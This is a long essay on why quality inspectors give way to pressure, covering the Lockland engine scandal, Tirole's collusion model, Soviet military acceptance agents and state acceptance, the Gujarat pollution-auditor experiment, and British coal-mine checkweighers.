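The engines are the best evidence for the defence. The committee reported that more than a quarter of them failed in at least one major part during a three-hour test run. This shows that the plant was making a lot of bad engines, but the test worked as intended if someone then repaired them. The Army later found from service histories that Lockland engines made between January and April 1943 had flown for an average of 669 hours. Another hundred, made just before 18 April, had run for more than 775 hours on average. Air Technical Service Command reports that the engines were judged to have performed satisfactorily.

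Averages can hide the failures that matter most. If ten of those hundred engines had failed on their first flight, the other ninety would have needed to average only about 860 hours to produce the same overall average. According to HistoryNet, faulty Lockland engines almost certainly killed airmen, though nobody could identify a specific crash. So most of the engines were probably good, as most of Daihatsu's cars were, and the inspectors probably had little say in which ones shipped.

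The court-martial found three Army officers, including Frank Greulich, the former chief inspector for the Army Air Forces, guilty of neglecting their duty to inspect the engines. It sentenced them to dismissal but acquitted all three of conspiring to subvert inspection and of lying to Truman's committee.

### When passing anything became dangerous

On 22 April 1943 the Army cut Lockland's rating from A to B and took back more of the inspection. It also doubled the time each engine had to run before acceptance, restoring the original requirement. In nearly all of the Army's re-inspections of spare parts, about 30 per cent of the parts were outside the tolerances on the drawings.

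The plant's output fell from 1,481 engines in April, against a target of 1,800, to 829 in May, against a target of 1,700. That summer, Time reported that production had fallen 85 per cent from its peak in March. It also reported a rumour that Truman's committee had planted undercover investigators in aircraft plants and terrified the inspectors with threats.

If inspectors were afraid, their incentives had reversed. Before the hearings, they risked a transfer for rejecting an engine but very little for passing a bad one. Afterwards, passing a bad engine could bring them before a Senate committee, and they were unlikely to be punished for being too strict. In signal detection terms, they had shifted their criterion towards rejection, but they might have been no better than before at telling good engines from bad.

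Fear was probably not the only cause. If the plant's test stands were already busy all day, doubling the running time would halve the number of engines they could handle, and May's output was 56 per cent of April's. The company blamed the inspection regime, while the Army insisted that its standards had not changed. Major Ainsley Stuart, an inspector at Lockland, advised the company to drop its "attitude of stalling". The company, the Army and Stuart each had something to gain from their own explanation, and the production figures alone are not enough to tell which is right. Any of these explanations could be true without the engines having become worse.

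The Navy, which also used these engines, agreed that Lockland needed correcting but objected that the loss of output was out of proportion to the irregularities. The objection was reasonable, since the Navy needed the engines for its torpedo bombers. Production did recover. *Engine Production at Wright 'Way Up'*, a Cincinnati Post clipping from around the time of the officers' trial, quotes two senators from Truman's committee who said output was high again, and dates the start of the recovery to a hearing the previous August.

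### Four reasons for an inspector to give way

An inspector may need the worker's goodwill. The plant inspectors on the wing line saw the same mechanics every day, and a resentful mechanic can make an inspector's job much harder without breaking any rule. He can call for an inspection whenever one is allowed, answer only what he is asked, and stop mentioning faults he notices. A lenient inspector may therefore hear about more problems than a strict one. An inspector could reasonably overlook some tapping so that mechanics would tell him about a cracked part.

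The inspector may also share the worker's output target. If her bonus or her department's reputation depends on how many units ship, every rejection is bad for her. Soviet factory inspectors were in this position, and auditors paid by the firms they audit are in a similar one. This can happen even if no worker is friendly to her, and it should be worst at the end of the month, when the factory is behind.

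Pressure from superiors was the main problem at Lockland. Inspectors passed parts they still believed were defective because they expected the company to appeal and the Army to give in. The inspectors who complained to the Senate were not trying to keep anyone's goodwill.

The last reason is that inspectors deferred to people with more skill. Suppose an inspector rejects a gear because of an acid spot, and an experienced engineer tells him the spot is harmless. The engineer may well be right. An inspector who cannot tell a harmless departure from the drawing from a dangerous one can either insist on the drawing and look pedantic, or take the engineer's word. If skilled people are usually right in such disputes, he may even make fewer mistakes by giving way.

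An inspector who asks an engineer about a gear should consider what the engineer would have said if the gear were bad. If the engineer gains when the gear passes, he might call it harmless either way, and then the inspector learns nothing from his opinion, however much the engineer knows about gears. The inspector would learn more from a skilled person who does not know whose gear it is or who wants it passed.

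The right remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Moving inspectors between departments makes it harder for them to form friendships, but it would have done nothing at Lockland, where transfers were the threat. Better instruments help an inspector who gives way because he is unsure, but not one who is already sure and expects to lose the appeal. One way to find out the cause is to have inspectors write down their judgement privately before anyone argues with them. If the private judgement matches the official one, the inspector either agrees with the worker or can't see the fault. If it is much harsher, someone or something is changing his answer.

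### The price of an inspector's silence

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard mathematical model of collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In the model, a *principal* owns the business and keeps the profit, an *agent* does the work, and a *supervisor* reports on the agent to the principal.

What the agent produces depends on how productive he is at the job and how hard he works:

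output = productivity + effort.

The principal sees only the output. Say the principal wants 100 units. If the job is difficult, productivity contributes 40 and the agent has to supply 60 units of effort. If it is easy, productivity contributes 60 and the agent has to supply only 40. An agent with an easy job therefore wants the principal to think it is difficult, so that he is paid for 60 units of effort while supplying 40. The men in Roy's machine shop did much the same when they slowed down for the time-study man.

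The supervisor sometimes gets proof of how productive the agent is and sometimes learns nothing. He can hide the proof but can't forge it. If he has proof that the job is easy, the agent would like to pay him to say he found nothing.

The same reasoning applies to an inspector who finds a skimped part. Suppose her silence is worth $50 to the worker, because that is what he would lose if she reported him. He will offer up to $50. But passing it on is wasteful. He may not dare to hand over cash, so he does her favours instead, and $50 worth of trouble to him may be worth only $25 to her. To keep her honest, the factory must make reporting at least as attractive as silence:

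reward for reporting ≥ value of silence to the worker × share that reaches the inspector.

Here the factory must offer a reward of at least $50 × 0.5 = $25. It does not have to match the full $50, because the worker cannot deliver all of that amount.

A factory can influence the share that gets through. If the two are old friends who know exactly what the other wants, perhaps 90 per cent gets through, and the reward must be $45. If they hardly know each other and only 10 per cent gets through, $5 is enough. Taylor's foreman brought the share close to zero by keeping the over-inspectors from knowing whose lots they were checking.

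Rewards may also cost less than they appear to. If the inspector finds a skimped part in one inspection out of ten, a $25 reward averages $2.50 per inspection, and the factory could lower her basic pay by that amount. An inspector who cared only about her average income would accept this, and the factory would pay nothing extra for her honesty. Most people dislike having their pay depend on luck, so she will probably want a higher average income in return. Faure-Grimaud et al. (2005), in *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion*, found that the cost of preventing collusion rises with the supervisor's dislike of risk, but that in their model the principal (here, the factory) always prefers to prevent it.

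A worker can also pay the inspector not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose looking costs the inspector $1 in effort and reveals a skimped part half the time. The worker's expected loss if she looks is then $25, and if he offers her all of it, $12.50 reaches her. With a reward of $25, looking would bring her an average of $12.50 minus the $1 of effort, or $11.50, so she would rather take the worker's payment. The reward has to rise to $27 for looking to bring her as much as the payment does.

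If looking costs $5 and reveals a skimped part only one time in ten, the same calculation gives $75. This agrees with Bac and Kucuksenel's finding that the principal can ignore this kind of deal when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. The deal could be a serious problem when an inspector has to take an engine apart to find anything.

### What the model leaves out

The supervisor in Tirole's model cannot invent evidence and does not make mistakes, but real inspectors do both. The inspector in the earlier example rejected 78 of 1,000 pieces, 40 correctly and 38 wrongly. At $25 per rejection, the factory would pay her $950 for her mistakes, and she could earn more by wrongly rejecting more pieces. She could also threaten to reject a worker's good pieces unless he did her favours. A factory that rewards rejections therefore needs a way to check them, such as Taylor's chief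 inspector or his planted defects.

The model also assumes that the principal wants the truth. At Lockland, the inspectors' superiors often preferred not to hear it, and reporting could hurt an inspector. Suppose each report carries a one in ten chance of a transfer that the inspector would pay $1,000 to avoid. Reporting then costs her $100 on average, so the reward has to rise from $25 to $125. A principal who wanted the truth could get it for less by stopping the transfers.

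It is hard to say who the principal was on the wing line. The Air Force lost something when inspectors ignored tapping, but the plant's managers got their wings out on time. No one at the plant seems to have negotiated a bribe, though one could describe the inspector's easier working day as one and estimate its value. New inspectors and mechanics copied how people there behaved, and a reward for reporting might have changed little if coworkers shunned everyone who earned it.

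The model does not explain deference either, because its supervisor always understands what he has found. It also does not easily explain why the Army inspectors complained to the Senate, when they could expect no reward and had already seen what happened to colleagues who would not "get along".

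## Did it help when the inspector answered to someone else?

In Soviet weapons factories, inspectors who worked for the factory's director checked the goods first, and inspectors who worked for the army then checked them again. Munitions factory no. 184 made 6.6 million shell cases in the first nine months of 1940. Its own inspectors scrapped 2.74 per cent of them, about 180,000. The army's inspectors then scrapped a further 10.5 per cent, close to 700,000. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) takes these figures from the once-secret files of the Communist Party's audit commission.

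A second inspection normally finds less than the first, as it did with the ball bearings in 1957, but here it found nearly four times as much. The factory's inspectors must have been less able than the army's to spot bad cases, or less willing to reject them, unless many of the cases the army scrapped were good.

An inspector is *independent* if someone other than the inspected party hires, pays and can dismiss them. The Army's inspectors at Lockland were independent in this sense, but the company still got its way because the inspectors' superiors took its side. The Soviet records cover a longer period and several arrangements, so they give a better idea of how much independence can help.

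### Inspectors who worked for the director

Officially, a Soviet factory could deliver only goods that its department of technical control had approved. The department's staff worked on site and knew the products, but they lacked power over the director, who was responsible for most evasion of the rule because he had an output plan to fulfil.

Several heads of these departments described their position at a meeting in the armament ministry in October 1947. One said that when he labelled goods substandard, the director would order him not to scrap them. Managers at his factory settled 99 per cent of disputes in favour of production. Before the war, another head had refused to pass defective goods without a written instruction. The director gave way, but sacked him two months later. A third had tried to cable the ministry about the pressure on him, but the director stopped the cable, saying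 that only he could communicate with the ministry. The participants agreed unanimously that, ideally, the departments would be freed from the directors' influence.

The ministries were not obviously better placed to oversee the inspectors, since each ministry had its own plan to meet. When the inspectors at the Red Etna factory became strict in 1940, a ministry official accused them of being too cautious. He went through the warehouse himself, labelled goods serviceable, and replaced the head of inspection.

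These inspectors may simply have been worse at the job than the army's. We can check this using a case from a shoe factory at Zaraysk, near Moscow. V. Nikitin, the director of a regional state inspection centre, described it in an article that the US government's translation service published in Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988). Nikitin reported that when his staff accepted shoes alongside the factory's own inspectors, the share of first-grade shoes fell sharply. As soon as his staff left, almost all the shoes were first-grade again.

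The skills of the shoemakers and the factory's inspectors can hardly have changed that quickly, so a change in skill does not explain the recovery. However, Nikitin gave no figures, and he was arguing for more outside inspection. Nobody re-graded the shoes to check whether his staff or the factory's inspectors had graded them more accurately.

### The army's men in the factory

Unlike most buyers, the Red Army could not go to another seller when it got a bad product, because the state had given most weapons a single supplier. In 1927 two of its commanders proposed giving the army a say in the defence industry's appointments, plans and investment. The leadership rejected the idea, and Markevich and Harrison think Stalin preferred to keep soldiers and industrialists at odds. From 1930 the army relied instead on its military representatives in the factories, whom Markevich and Harrison call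 military agents.

An agent could enter any part of the factory at any hour and read all its technical documents. He could refuse goods and, if necessary, stop production. Only the defence ministry paid him, and he could not accept rewards from the factory. By 1940 there were 20,281 agents and supporting staff. The army valued them enough to reject three wartime proposals to save manpower by merging the separate teams of its purchasing departments.

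Refusing goods was the agent's only effective sanction. Markevich and Harrison found one case in which an agent tried to have managers prosecuted for supplying substandard goods, and the court doubted the accusations. But if he refused enough of the output, the factory missed its plan, and workers, managers and ministry officials lost their bonuses. At two armament factories in 1946 and 1947, agents rejected more than 40 per cent of the output. In March 1938 an agent refused another factory's entire output for the month because of badly installed electric plugs.

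The Tula gun factory made 3,000 carbines in January and February 1934 and presented them for acceptance 23,000 times, or almost eight times each. In those two months the army accepted only 800 rifles and none of the factory's 106 machine guns. The factory may have repaired each carbine before trying again, but it could also have gained by resubmitting carbines unrepaired. If an inspector has a one in ten chance of wrongly passing a bad carbine on each attempt, and his mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets through at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. A factory that is allowed to keep resubmitting bad work can therefore get much of it past an inspector who is quite reliable on each attempt.

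Managers also complained to higher authorities, which in the late 1930s could put an agent in danger. In April 1938 a workshop chief at aircraft factory no. 153 wrote to Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police, accusing an agent named Mikhailov of sabotage for scrapping good parts. The industry ministry investigated, upheld the charges and added that Mikhailov had links with "enemies of the people". The archives contain no record of what happened to him. Other complaints failed. In 1946 the director of factory no. 188 protested that agents were making him destroy good products, but a commission concluded that everything they had scrapped was substandard.

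There is little evidence of bribery. The defence ministry banned payments to agents three times in the 1930s, and a 1933 police report described factories setting aside money for them, so some payments must have occurred. But Markevich and Harrison found only one specific case. In 1936 a factory director named Davydov, who had an urgent order of aerial munitions for Spain, offered an agent cash to lower the standard, and the agent reported him. Many of the relevant police and court files remain closed. Agents also depended on the factories for housing and supplies, so a favour would have been hard to distinguish from a normal privilege.

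### Ninety-nine per cent of the tanks

In July 1943 the army accepted 99 per cent of the tanks that Soviet industry supplied. Defect counts survive only for particular factories, but they are bad. Of the T-34 tanks that factory no. 174 presented the following month, 4.5 per cent had no defects and more than half had at least three. Factory no. 183 kept records for most of the war:

| Factory no. 183 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
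|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks with no defects | 7% | 14% | 29.4% | 49% |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Tanks that the agent tested again | 36% | 13.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The defect counts come from the point of acceptance, so the agents recorded the faults and took the tanks anyway. This differs from flinching, in which an inspector writes down a false reading. The agents returned the worst tanks for repair, including about a tenth of factory no. 174's tanks between April and August 1943, but they eventually accepted nearly every tank.

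This was a reasonable choice in some cases, because an army fighting for its life may prefer a tank with a minor fault to no tank. But technical faults caused 12 per cent of Soviet tank losses over the whole war, and a larger share in 1942 and 1943. A senior officer recalled an engagement near Stalingrad in which only about 100 of the 400 tanks took part. Factory no. 183 later improved, probably more because its workers gained experience than because of its inspectors. The factory had been put together from plants evacuated from five cities.

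The agents' superiors also wanted different things, because combat officers had to fight with the weapons and supply officers had to fulfil a purchasing plan. In 1939 auditors found that agents at aircraft factory no. 39 had been accepting unfinished aircraft in return for written guarantees, and had silently allowed iron rivets in place of alloy steel ones. The head of the air force's purchasing administration, Efimov, had called those who complained "cry-babies" and threatened them with dismissal. An agent who gave way there was therefore not disobeying the part of the military he reported to.

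### Why dates slipped more easily than standards

Agents gave way far more readily on delivery dates. Factories that had fallen behind often reported unfinished goods as finished, a practice known as *pripiski*. In 1944 an armament factory's director and its military agent reported in a signed cable that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 per cent of its April plan, though both knew that the figure included some of May's output. Party auditors uncovered many such cases, but agents had reported only two of them.

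The army had sent its agents mainly to protect quality. Factories often asked for leeway on quantity in return for maintaining quality, and an agent could grant it without accepting a bad gun. His superiors were also willing to approve late deliveries. In the 1944 case, an official defended the false report as a way "to avoid a breakdown of the plan".

A late gun also does less lasting damage than a bad one. Suppose a factory that makes 1,000 guns a month claims 100 of May's guns in April. It starts May 100 short and may have to claim some of June's guns to make up the difference, but however long this continues, its total is overstated only by the guns it most recently claimed early. A bad gun stays bad after the army has accepted it. This may be why an agent could lie about dates and still consider himself loyal to the army.

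### Why the rejections never stopped

Even after years of dealing with each other, the army and the factories did not settle on a quality that both could accept, which would have left the agents with nothing to reject. Markevich and Harrison explain why with a simple model. In it, the army always hopes for goods somewhat better than the last batch and rejects more of them the further they fall short, while the factory makes an effort only in response to rejections.

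Let quality have a score, and suppose the army hopes for 10 points more than last time. It rejects 2 per cent of the output for every point by which the goods fall short. The factory raises its quality by one point above what it would choose freely for every 5 per cent of output that the army rejected last time. If quality is steady, it is always 10 points short of the army's hopes, so

rejection rate = 10 points × 2 per cent per point = 20 per cent,

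and quality settles 20 ÷ 5 = 4 points above what the factory would have chosen. If the army stopped rejecting, it would lose those 4 points.

In the model, the army cannot raise quality indefinitely by being stricter. If it rejected 4 per cent for every missing point, the steady state would be 40 per cent rejection and 8 extra points of quality. But that steady state is unstable, because each side overreacts to the other and quality swings more widely each time. The model also assumes that the army is never satisfied, which makes some rejection inevitable. Still, it shows why a high rejection rate need not mean that inspection is failing, and why an inspector who has to buy something cannot refuse very often.

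### Was it really independence?

The army's agents differed from the factory's inspectors in more than who employed them. According to an official Soviet account that Harrison and Simonov quote, most agents were engineers. They were also better paid. One speaker at the 1947 meeting said that factory inspectors earned an average of 400 roubles a month, while the agents' civilian staff earned 600 and the officers up to 2,000. The army also considered it normal for acceptance work to take up no more than half of the agents' working day. A factory inspector complained that one team took 40 minutes to make its decisions and could then "catch flies, sing songs".

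Lack of time affected even the army's own agents. A 1937 audit of army footwear found that each agent had to cover four to six factories or more and could not check any of them systematically. At some factories, up to half the footwear that agents had accepted was substandard. These agents worked for the defence ministry too, but its supply officers also seem to have cared less about boots than about guns, so lack of time may not be the whole explanation.

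Skill is harder to separate from independence. In the early 1930s engineers were so scarce that the army lowered its standards for recruiting agents, and in 1933 the government admitted that the acceptance staff were not competent enough. Yet a few months later the agents at Tula were rejecting many guns. This suggests that independence made inspectors more willing to reject even before they were well qualified, though an unqualified inspector may also reject more good guns.

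### State acceptance in 1987

In January 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government extended outside inspection to civilian industry. The scheme, called *gospriyemka* or state acceptance, put inspectors from the state standards committee into about 1,500 enterprises. They supplemented each factory's own department of technical control. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), which was based mainly on the Soviet press, these enterprises were only 3 per cent of industrial facilities but included many of the largest, and accounted for a fifth of industrial output and 60 per cent of civilian machine-building.

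Industrial output in January and February was lower than a year earlier, partly because the inspectors rejected so much and partly because of severe weather and transport problems. Between 10 and 20 per cent of production in those months was waiting for repair. *EKO* (1988), an issue of a Soviet management journal translated by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, includes an account from a manufacturer that had received no complaints about quality for two years. In its first month under state acceptance, it met only 85.3 per cent of its plan. While preparing for the scheme, its staff had found faults that they had dismissed as trivial for years. The earlier lack of complaints may mainly have meant that its customers had no other supplier.

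Workers lost bonuses when inspectors rejected their output. There had been at least five work stoppages by April, when Gorbachev said that some workers had lost 20 to 30 per cent of their wages and were not complaining. In March, employees at a plant in Kazakhstan refused to work after inspectors rejected every truck scale they had made. The head of one work team wrote to a minister that average earnings had dropped by 30 per cent and twenty people had retired. A party journal estimated that workers caused only a fifth of quality problems, and managers the rest. If that is roughly right, the scheme punished many people for old machines and poor materials they had not chosen.

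Managers soon found ways around the inspectors. One enterprise delayed the checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. A Ukrainian machine-tool factory hid the specifications. In Latvia, rejected bicycles and mopeds went back to the workshop, supposedly for repair, then straight to the shops. At least four factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home and shipped what they made that night. The director of a machine-building plant reused old acceptance stamps. Soviet law made managers criminally liable for repeatedly releasing bad products, but according to a state legal official, no law covered avoiding an inspection.

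Some inspectors gave in when rejected goods kept coming back. One plant sent the same defective industrial scales back to an inspector four times in a day, until he passed them. The Tula gun factory had used the same method half a century earlier. The Lyubertsy machine-tool plant handled the problem better by tying workers' bonuses to whether their output passed on the first, second or third attempt, so that repeated attempts would reduce their pay.

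Other factories got their requirements relaxed. An instrument plant in Kazakhstan obtained a five-month exemption, and the Vitebsk television factory persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and kinds of defects they would record. An instrument plant near Moscow obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents in less than six months. An honest inspector could then pass the same poor goods, because they met the new requirements.

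Rejections fell by 20 per cent from the first quarter to the second. Factories might have improved, inspectors might have relaxed, or the worst goods might no longer have reached them. CIA analysts found examples of all three. Some factories built measuring instruments they had never had, and some inspectors helped workers find the causes of defects. But a Moscow woman who had saved for three years bought a colour television with a state inspector's stamp on its certificate, and found that its legs were of different lengths and its screen went blank after an hour and a half.

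Buyers also had less influence under the civilian scheme than under the army's. An army that accepted a bad tank had to fight in it, so at least some officers had a strong reason to complain to the agents' superiors. A family with a broken television had no such influence. The state inspectors were independent of the factory director, but they answered to a government that wanted both better goods and the plan fulfilled. They relaxed most noticeably in March, when the quarterly figures were due.

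### The end of the scheme

In January 1988 the government was due to extend state acceptance to another 727 enterprises, nearly half of them suppliers to factories already in the scheme. Including suppliers addressed a weakness, because the factories could not make good products from bad parts. The expansion also required many more inspectors. Nikitin complained in May 1988 that the scheme covered some of the best plants in his region while neglecting others that needed it badly. He also admitted that his own service had suffered from years of open pressure on principled inspectors. Some staff had become skilled at adjusting their conclusions to suit whoever wanted them.

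By November 1989 the standards committee had a new chairman, Valeriy Sychev. In an interview in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1990), he said certification centres should replace state acceptance and promised to withdraw inspectors, without red tape, from enterprises with stable quality. He argued that state acceptance could identify poor quality but not fix it. The committee's inspectorate did not continue after the Soviet Union dissolved.

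Reformers had opposed the scheme from the start because they thought the best inspector was a customer who could buy elsewhere, but Soviet customers rarely could. A 1989 analysis of several thousand machine-building products found that 87 per cent had only one producer, and that buyers avoided taking suppliers to arbitration for fear of getting nothing. The 62 factory directors surveyed in 1987 said that consumers had little effect on quality and that monitoring agencies had considerably more. Even the head of the standards committee in 1987 agreed that the market should eventually regulate most quality, though he wanted to keep state inspectors for monopolies.

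The old priorities remained after the inspectors were gone. In *A Comparison of Russian and American Factory Quality Practices*, Pooley and Welsh (1994) surveyed 408 production workers and found that Russian factories put more emphasis on schedules and costs, and less on quality, than American ones. The survey covered only six Russian factories and relied on workers' opinions.

It is hard to say whether state acceptance improved Soviet goods. The government introduced it along with several other reforms, chose the factories itself, and had no reliable measure of quality from before. A fair test would need to assign the new inspectors at random among similar factories and separately check what they reported.

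### The auditors of Gujarat

Four economists ran such a test in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. State rules required polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors. The auditors had the skill and instruments for the job but little power, because one who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client.

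*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the regulator and 473 factories. About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians did *back-checks*, measuring the same emissions again at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

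Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent, so auditors reported about one violation in eight. Their readings also clustered just below the legal limit, as readings do when inspectors flinch. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

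Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported much more truthfully for the factories in the new system but kept reporting false readings for the others. This is stronger evidence than anything from the Soviet factories, because the auditors had the same training in both cases and already knew how to measure smoke.

The factories also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much factories typically differ from one another. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator could order a factory to close and was most likely to do so when violations were extreme. If the regulator had ignored the reports, honest auditors would probably have produced better data without reducing emissions.

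The experiment doesn't show which part of the package mattered most. Central payment stopped a factory from openly rewarding an auditor for silence, but the factory could still have paid him secretly, as in Tirole's model of collusion. The back-checks made such a deal riskier. They worked roughly like the planted defects used with Taylor's ball inspectors, because both let someone else check the inspector's work. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement.

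Another experiment with the same regulator, over much the same period, found a limit to taking decisions away from local officials. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) had the regulator's own staff inspect a random group of factories about twice as often. The extra visits turned up more violations but did little to reduce average pollution. When officials chose which factories to visit, they used knowledge that a random draw ignored and concentrated on the extreme polluters. The study estimated that these visits cut pollution three times as much as random ones. It may therefore be better to assign inspectors at random but let officials choose which factories to inspect.

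### Should inspectors move on?

An inspector who returns to the same factory learns where problems are likely to be. She also gets to know the people who would suffer if she reported a problem. Whether a regulator should rotate its inspectors depends on which effect is larger.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Better-trained teams reported more. The study was not an experiment, so a factory may really have had fewer violations by an auditor's second visit because it fixed some after the first, although the researchers tried to allow for such differences.

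Later defects are a better test because an inspector cannot hide them by leaving them out of a report. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared US government inspections of medical device plants with later product recalls. The inspections predicted recalls less well when the same investigator kept returning to a plant. Familiarity seems to have led investigators to miss or excuse more problems than it helped them find.

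Rotation may also improve inspectors' work before they are replaced. Chinese rules require the partner in charge of a company's financial audit to step down after a fixed number of years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner knew that a successor would soon review the same books. If that is the main reason, an occasional unannounced second inspection might achieve much of the benefit while keeping an inspector who knows the plant.

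Changing an inspector's employer or route does not stop her from getting tired. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, found that food-safety inspectors recorded fewer violations later in their working day and more after visiting a place with many violations. The restaurants did not hire or pay these inspectors, but the results still depended partly on the inspectors' earlier visits.

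## What happened when each side had its own checker?

British coal miners wanted a man of their own, rather than a neutral inspector, to stand beside the owner's man at the scales, and in 1860 Parliament gave them the right to appoint one. His legal title was *checkweigher*, though Scottish miners preferred "justice man".

Hewers, the men who cut the coal, were usually paid by the ton. They loaded the coal into small wagons, called tubs or hutches, and sent it to the surface. There the owner's weigher weighed each tub, subtracted the weight of the empty tub (the *tare*), made a deduction for any stone, and recorded the hewer's earnings. The hewer was still underground, so he did not see the weighing or the deductions.

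A hewer paid by weight could gain by sending up stone with the coal, and the weigher had not seen how the stone got into the tub. The owner gained from every pound the weigher left out, and the hewer had neither the information nor the power to challenge the weigher's figure, so in this trade the inspector could cheat the worker. Some owners regularly condemned a share of the tubs as badly filled and paid nothing for them.

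Many colliery owners originally paid miners by the tub, without weighing the coal. In Hansard (1905), the official record of Parliament's debates, the MP Compton Rickett explained that tubs tended to get bigger as collieries expanded. He did not accuse the owners of intending fraud, but the miners lost by it. The owners replied that small coal filled the gaps between the lumps, so a tub's volume was a better guide than its weight to how much large coal it held. In 1872 Parliament settled on payment by weight, partly because the owners themselves sold coal by weight.

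### What a tub was worth

The sums at stake on each tub were small. A witness from a pit near Wigan gave a price of 2s 1d a ton in 1901, and Hansard's report of a Lanarkshire complaint ten years earlier gave a limit of about 8 hundredweight for a hutch. At the Wigan price, which is 25 old pence for 20 hundredweight, the hewer earned 1¼ pence per hundredweight.

Suppose the scale reads 12¼ hundredweight and the empty tub weighs 4. The contents weigh 8¼ hundredweight and would be worth 10.3 pence if they were all coal. The owner's weigher sees stone and wants to deduct a full hundredweight, which leaves 9.1 pence. The checkweigher thinks half a hundredweight is enough, which leaves 9.7 pence. The difference is only five-eighths of a penny, but if the larger deduction is made on ten tubs a day, the hewer loses 6¼ pence, or more than 6 per cent of his pay.

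An error in the tare is harder to notice. If the weigher's figure for the empty tub is seven pounds too high, the hewer loses less than a tenth of a penny on each tub, but a pit that raises 1,000 tubs a day saves 6s 6d a day, or about £80 over 250 working days. An MP who had been a checkweigher for 25 years said in Hansard (1919) that he remembered only one dispute about weighing. In that dispute, someone had altered the tare by a few pounds in the men's favour, and the manager ordered the weigher to change it back.

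The *Coal Mines Regulation Act, 1887*, in the Irish Statute Book, allowed a third person to settle a disagreement over stone. The two sides chose this person or, failing that, the chairman of a local court appointed one. That was too much trouble over five-eighths of a penny. Many collieries instead agreed on an average deduction for all the tubs from a seam.

Average deductions for stone prevented a lot of arguments, but they also gave each man less reason to keep stone out of his coal. If 100 men share an average, a hewer who sends up an extra hundredweight of stone earns another 1¼ pence. Once the average rises to include that stone, his share of the extra deduction is about an eightieth of a penny.

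A contract could also redefine the ton. According to Hansard, a Lanarkshire MP complained in 1887 that miners there had to supply 22½ hundredweight for a ton instead of 20, which cut their pay by 11 per cent. The home secretary, Henry Matthews, said that an owner who forced this on a miner could be fined, with half the fine going to the informer. But if the miner had agreed to a price for 22½ hundredweight, the law on weights could not help him. A checkweigher could not help him either, because the weight was correct.

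### A checker the owner could not dismiss

The 1860 law let miners choose a checkweigher only from those who already worked at the pit, so the owner could sack him. At Barnsley, a colliery dismissed Normansell soon after the miners appointed him and kept him away from the pit head. The union spent two years in court getting him back. Other owners fenced off the weights so that the checkweigher could not see them clearly.

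Parliament gave the men's check weigher much better protection in 1887. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Appointment on part of men, and removal, of check weigher*, he could stand wherever the owner's weigher weighed the coal or decided deductions, test the scale, check the tares, keep his own account and tell the men what he found. He could not interfere with the weighing or the running of the mine, and if he was absent the owner's weigher could usually carry on without him. The owner could remove him only by convincing a court that he had overstepped these limits, and the men could then appoint another. A weigher who obstructed him, or altered the scale or the tare to prevent a correct account, committed an offence.

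The miners paid the checkweigher themselves. If a majority elected him by ballot, the *Coal Mines Regulation Act, 1887* let him recover a share of his wages from every man at the mine who was paid by weight, including those who had voted against him. If the checkweigher earned 40 shillings (480 pence) a week, hiring one alone would cost the hewer in the example far more than the 37½ pence he would lose to excessive deductions on 60 tubs a week. Divided among 100 men, the cost is less than 5 pence each. But each man would save more by letting the other 99 pay, which is why the law had to make the levy compulsory. Scottish Shale's *Checkweighman* quotes a shale miner from a later period who remembered paying a shilling a week.

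Neither side could be sure the scale was accurate unless someone else tested it. Early in 1887 a Scottish court held that the local inspector of weights and measures did not have to visit a colliery unless the miners or the owner paid his travelling expenses. According to Hansard, Matthews told MPs that in the same case scales had turned out to be wrong at three collieries, two of them in the miners' favour. The owners were fined in all three cases. Under the new law, a public inspector tested every colliery's scales at least once every six months, and sooner if he had reason to suspect them. The two errors in the miners' favour suggest why these tests mattered even with a checkweigher present, because he had little reason to complain about an error that raised his men's pay.

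### How owners got round the law

Owners who could not dismiss the checkweigher could still put pressure on the men who elected him. In 1889 Keir Hardie, the miners' union secretary, wrote to the overman who ran Knockterra pit underground to say that the men had elected Richard Young as checkweigher. The owners refused to accept notice from an outsider, and according to Hansard a sheriff at Ayr agreed that they had not had sufficient notice. Two of the miners then delivered a notice themselves, and the overman dismissed them. Matthews told the Commons that the overman did this because they had been absent from work. The two miners eventually got their jobs back, and Young took up his post.

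In 1891 an MP told Parliament that several Lanarkshire mine owners had refused to accept the checkweigher their miners chose, and had threatened to close the pit if the miners insisted on him (Hansard). Scotland's Court of Session had held that this was legal. By 1893 owners were ending the miners' contracts and offering new ones only if the miners did not appoint the same checkweigher. The government's chief law officer in Scotland admitted that the law did not effectively secure the miners' right to choose their checkweigher (Hansard).

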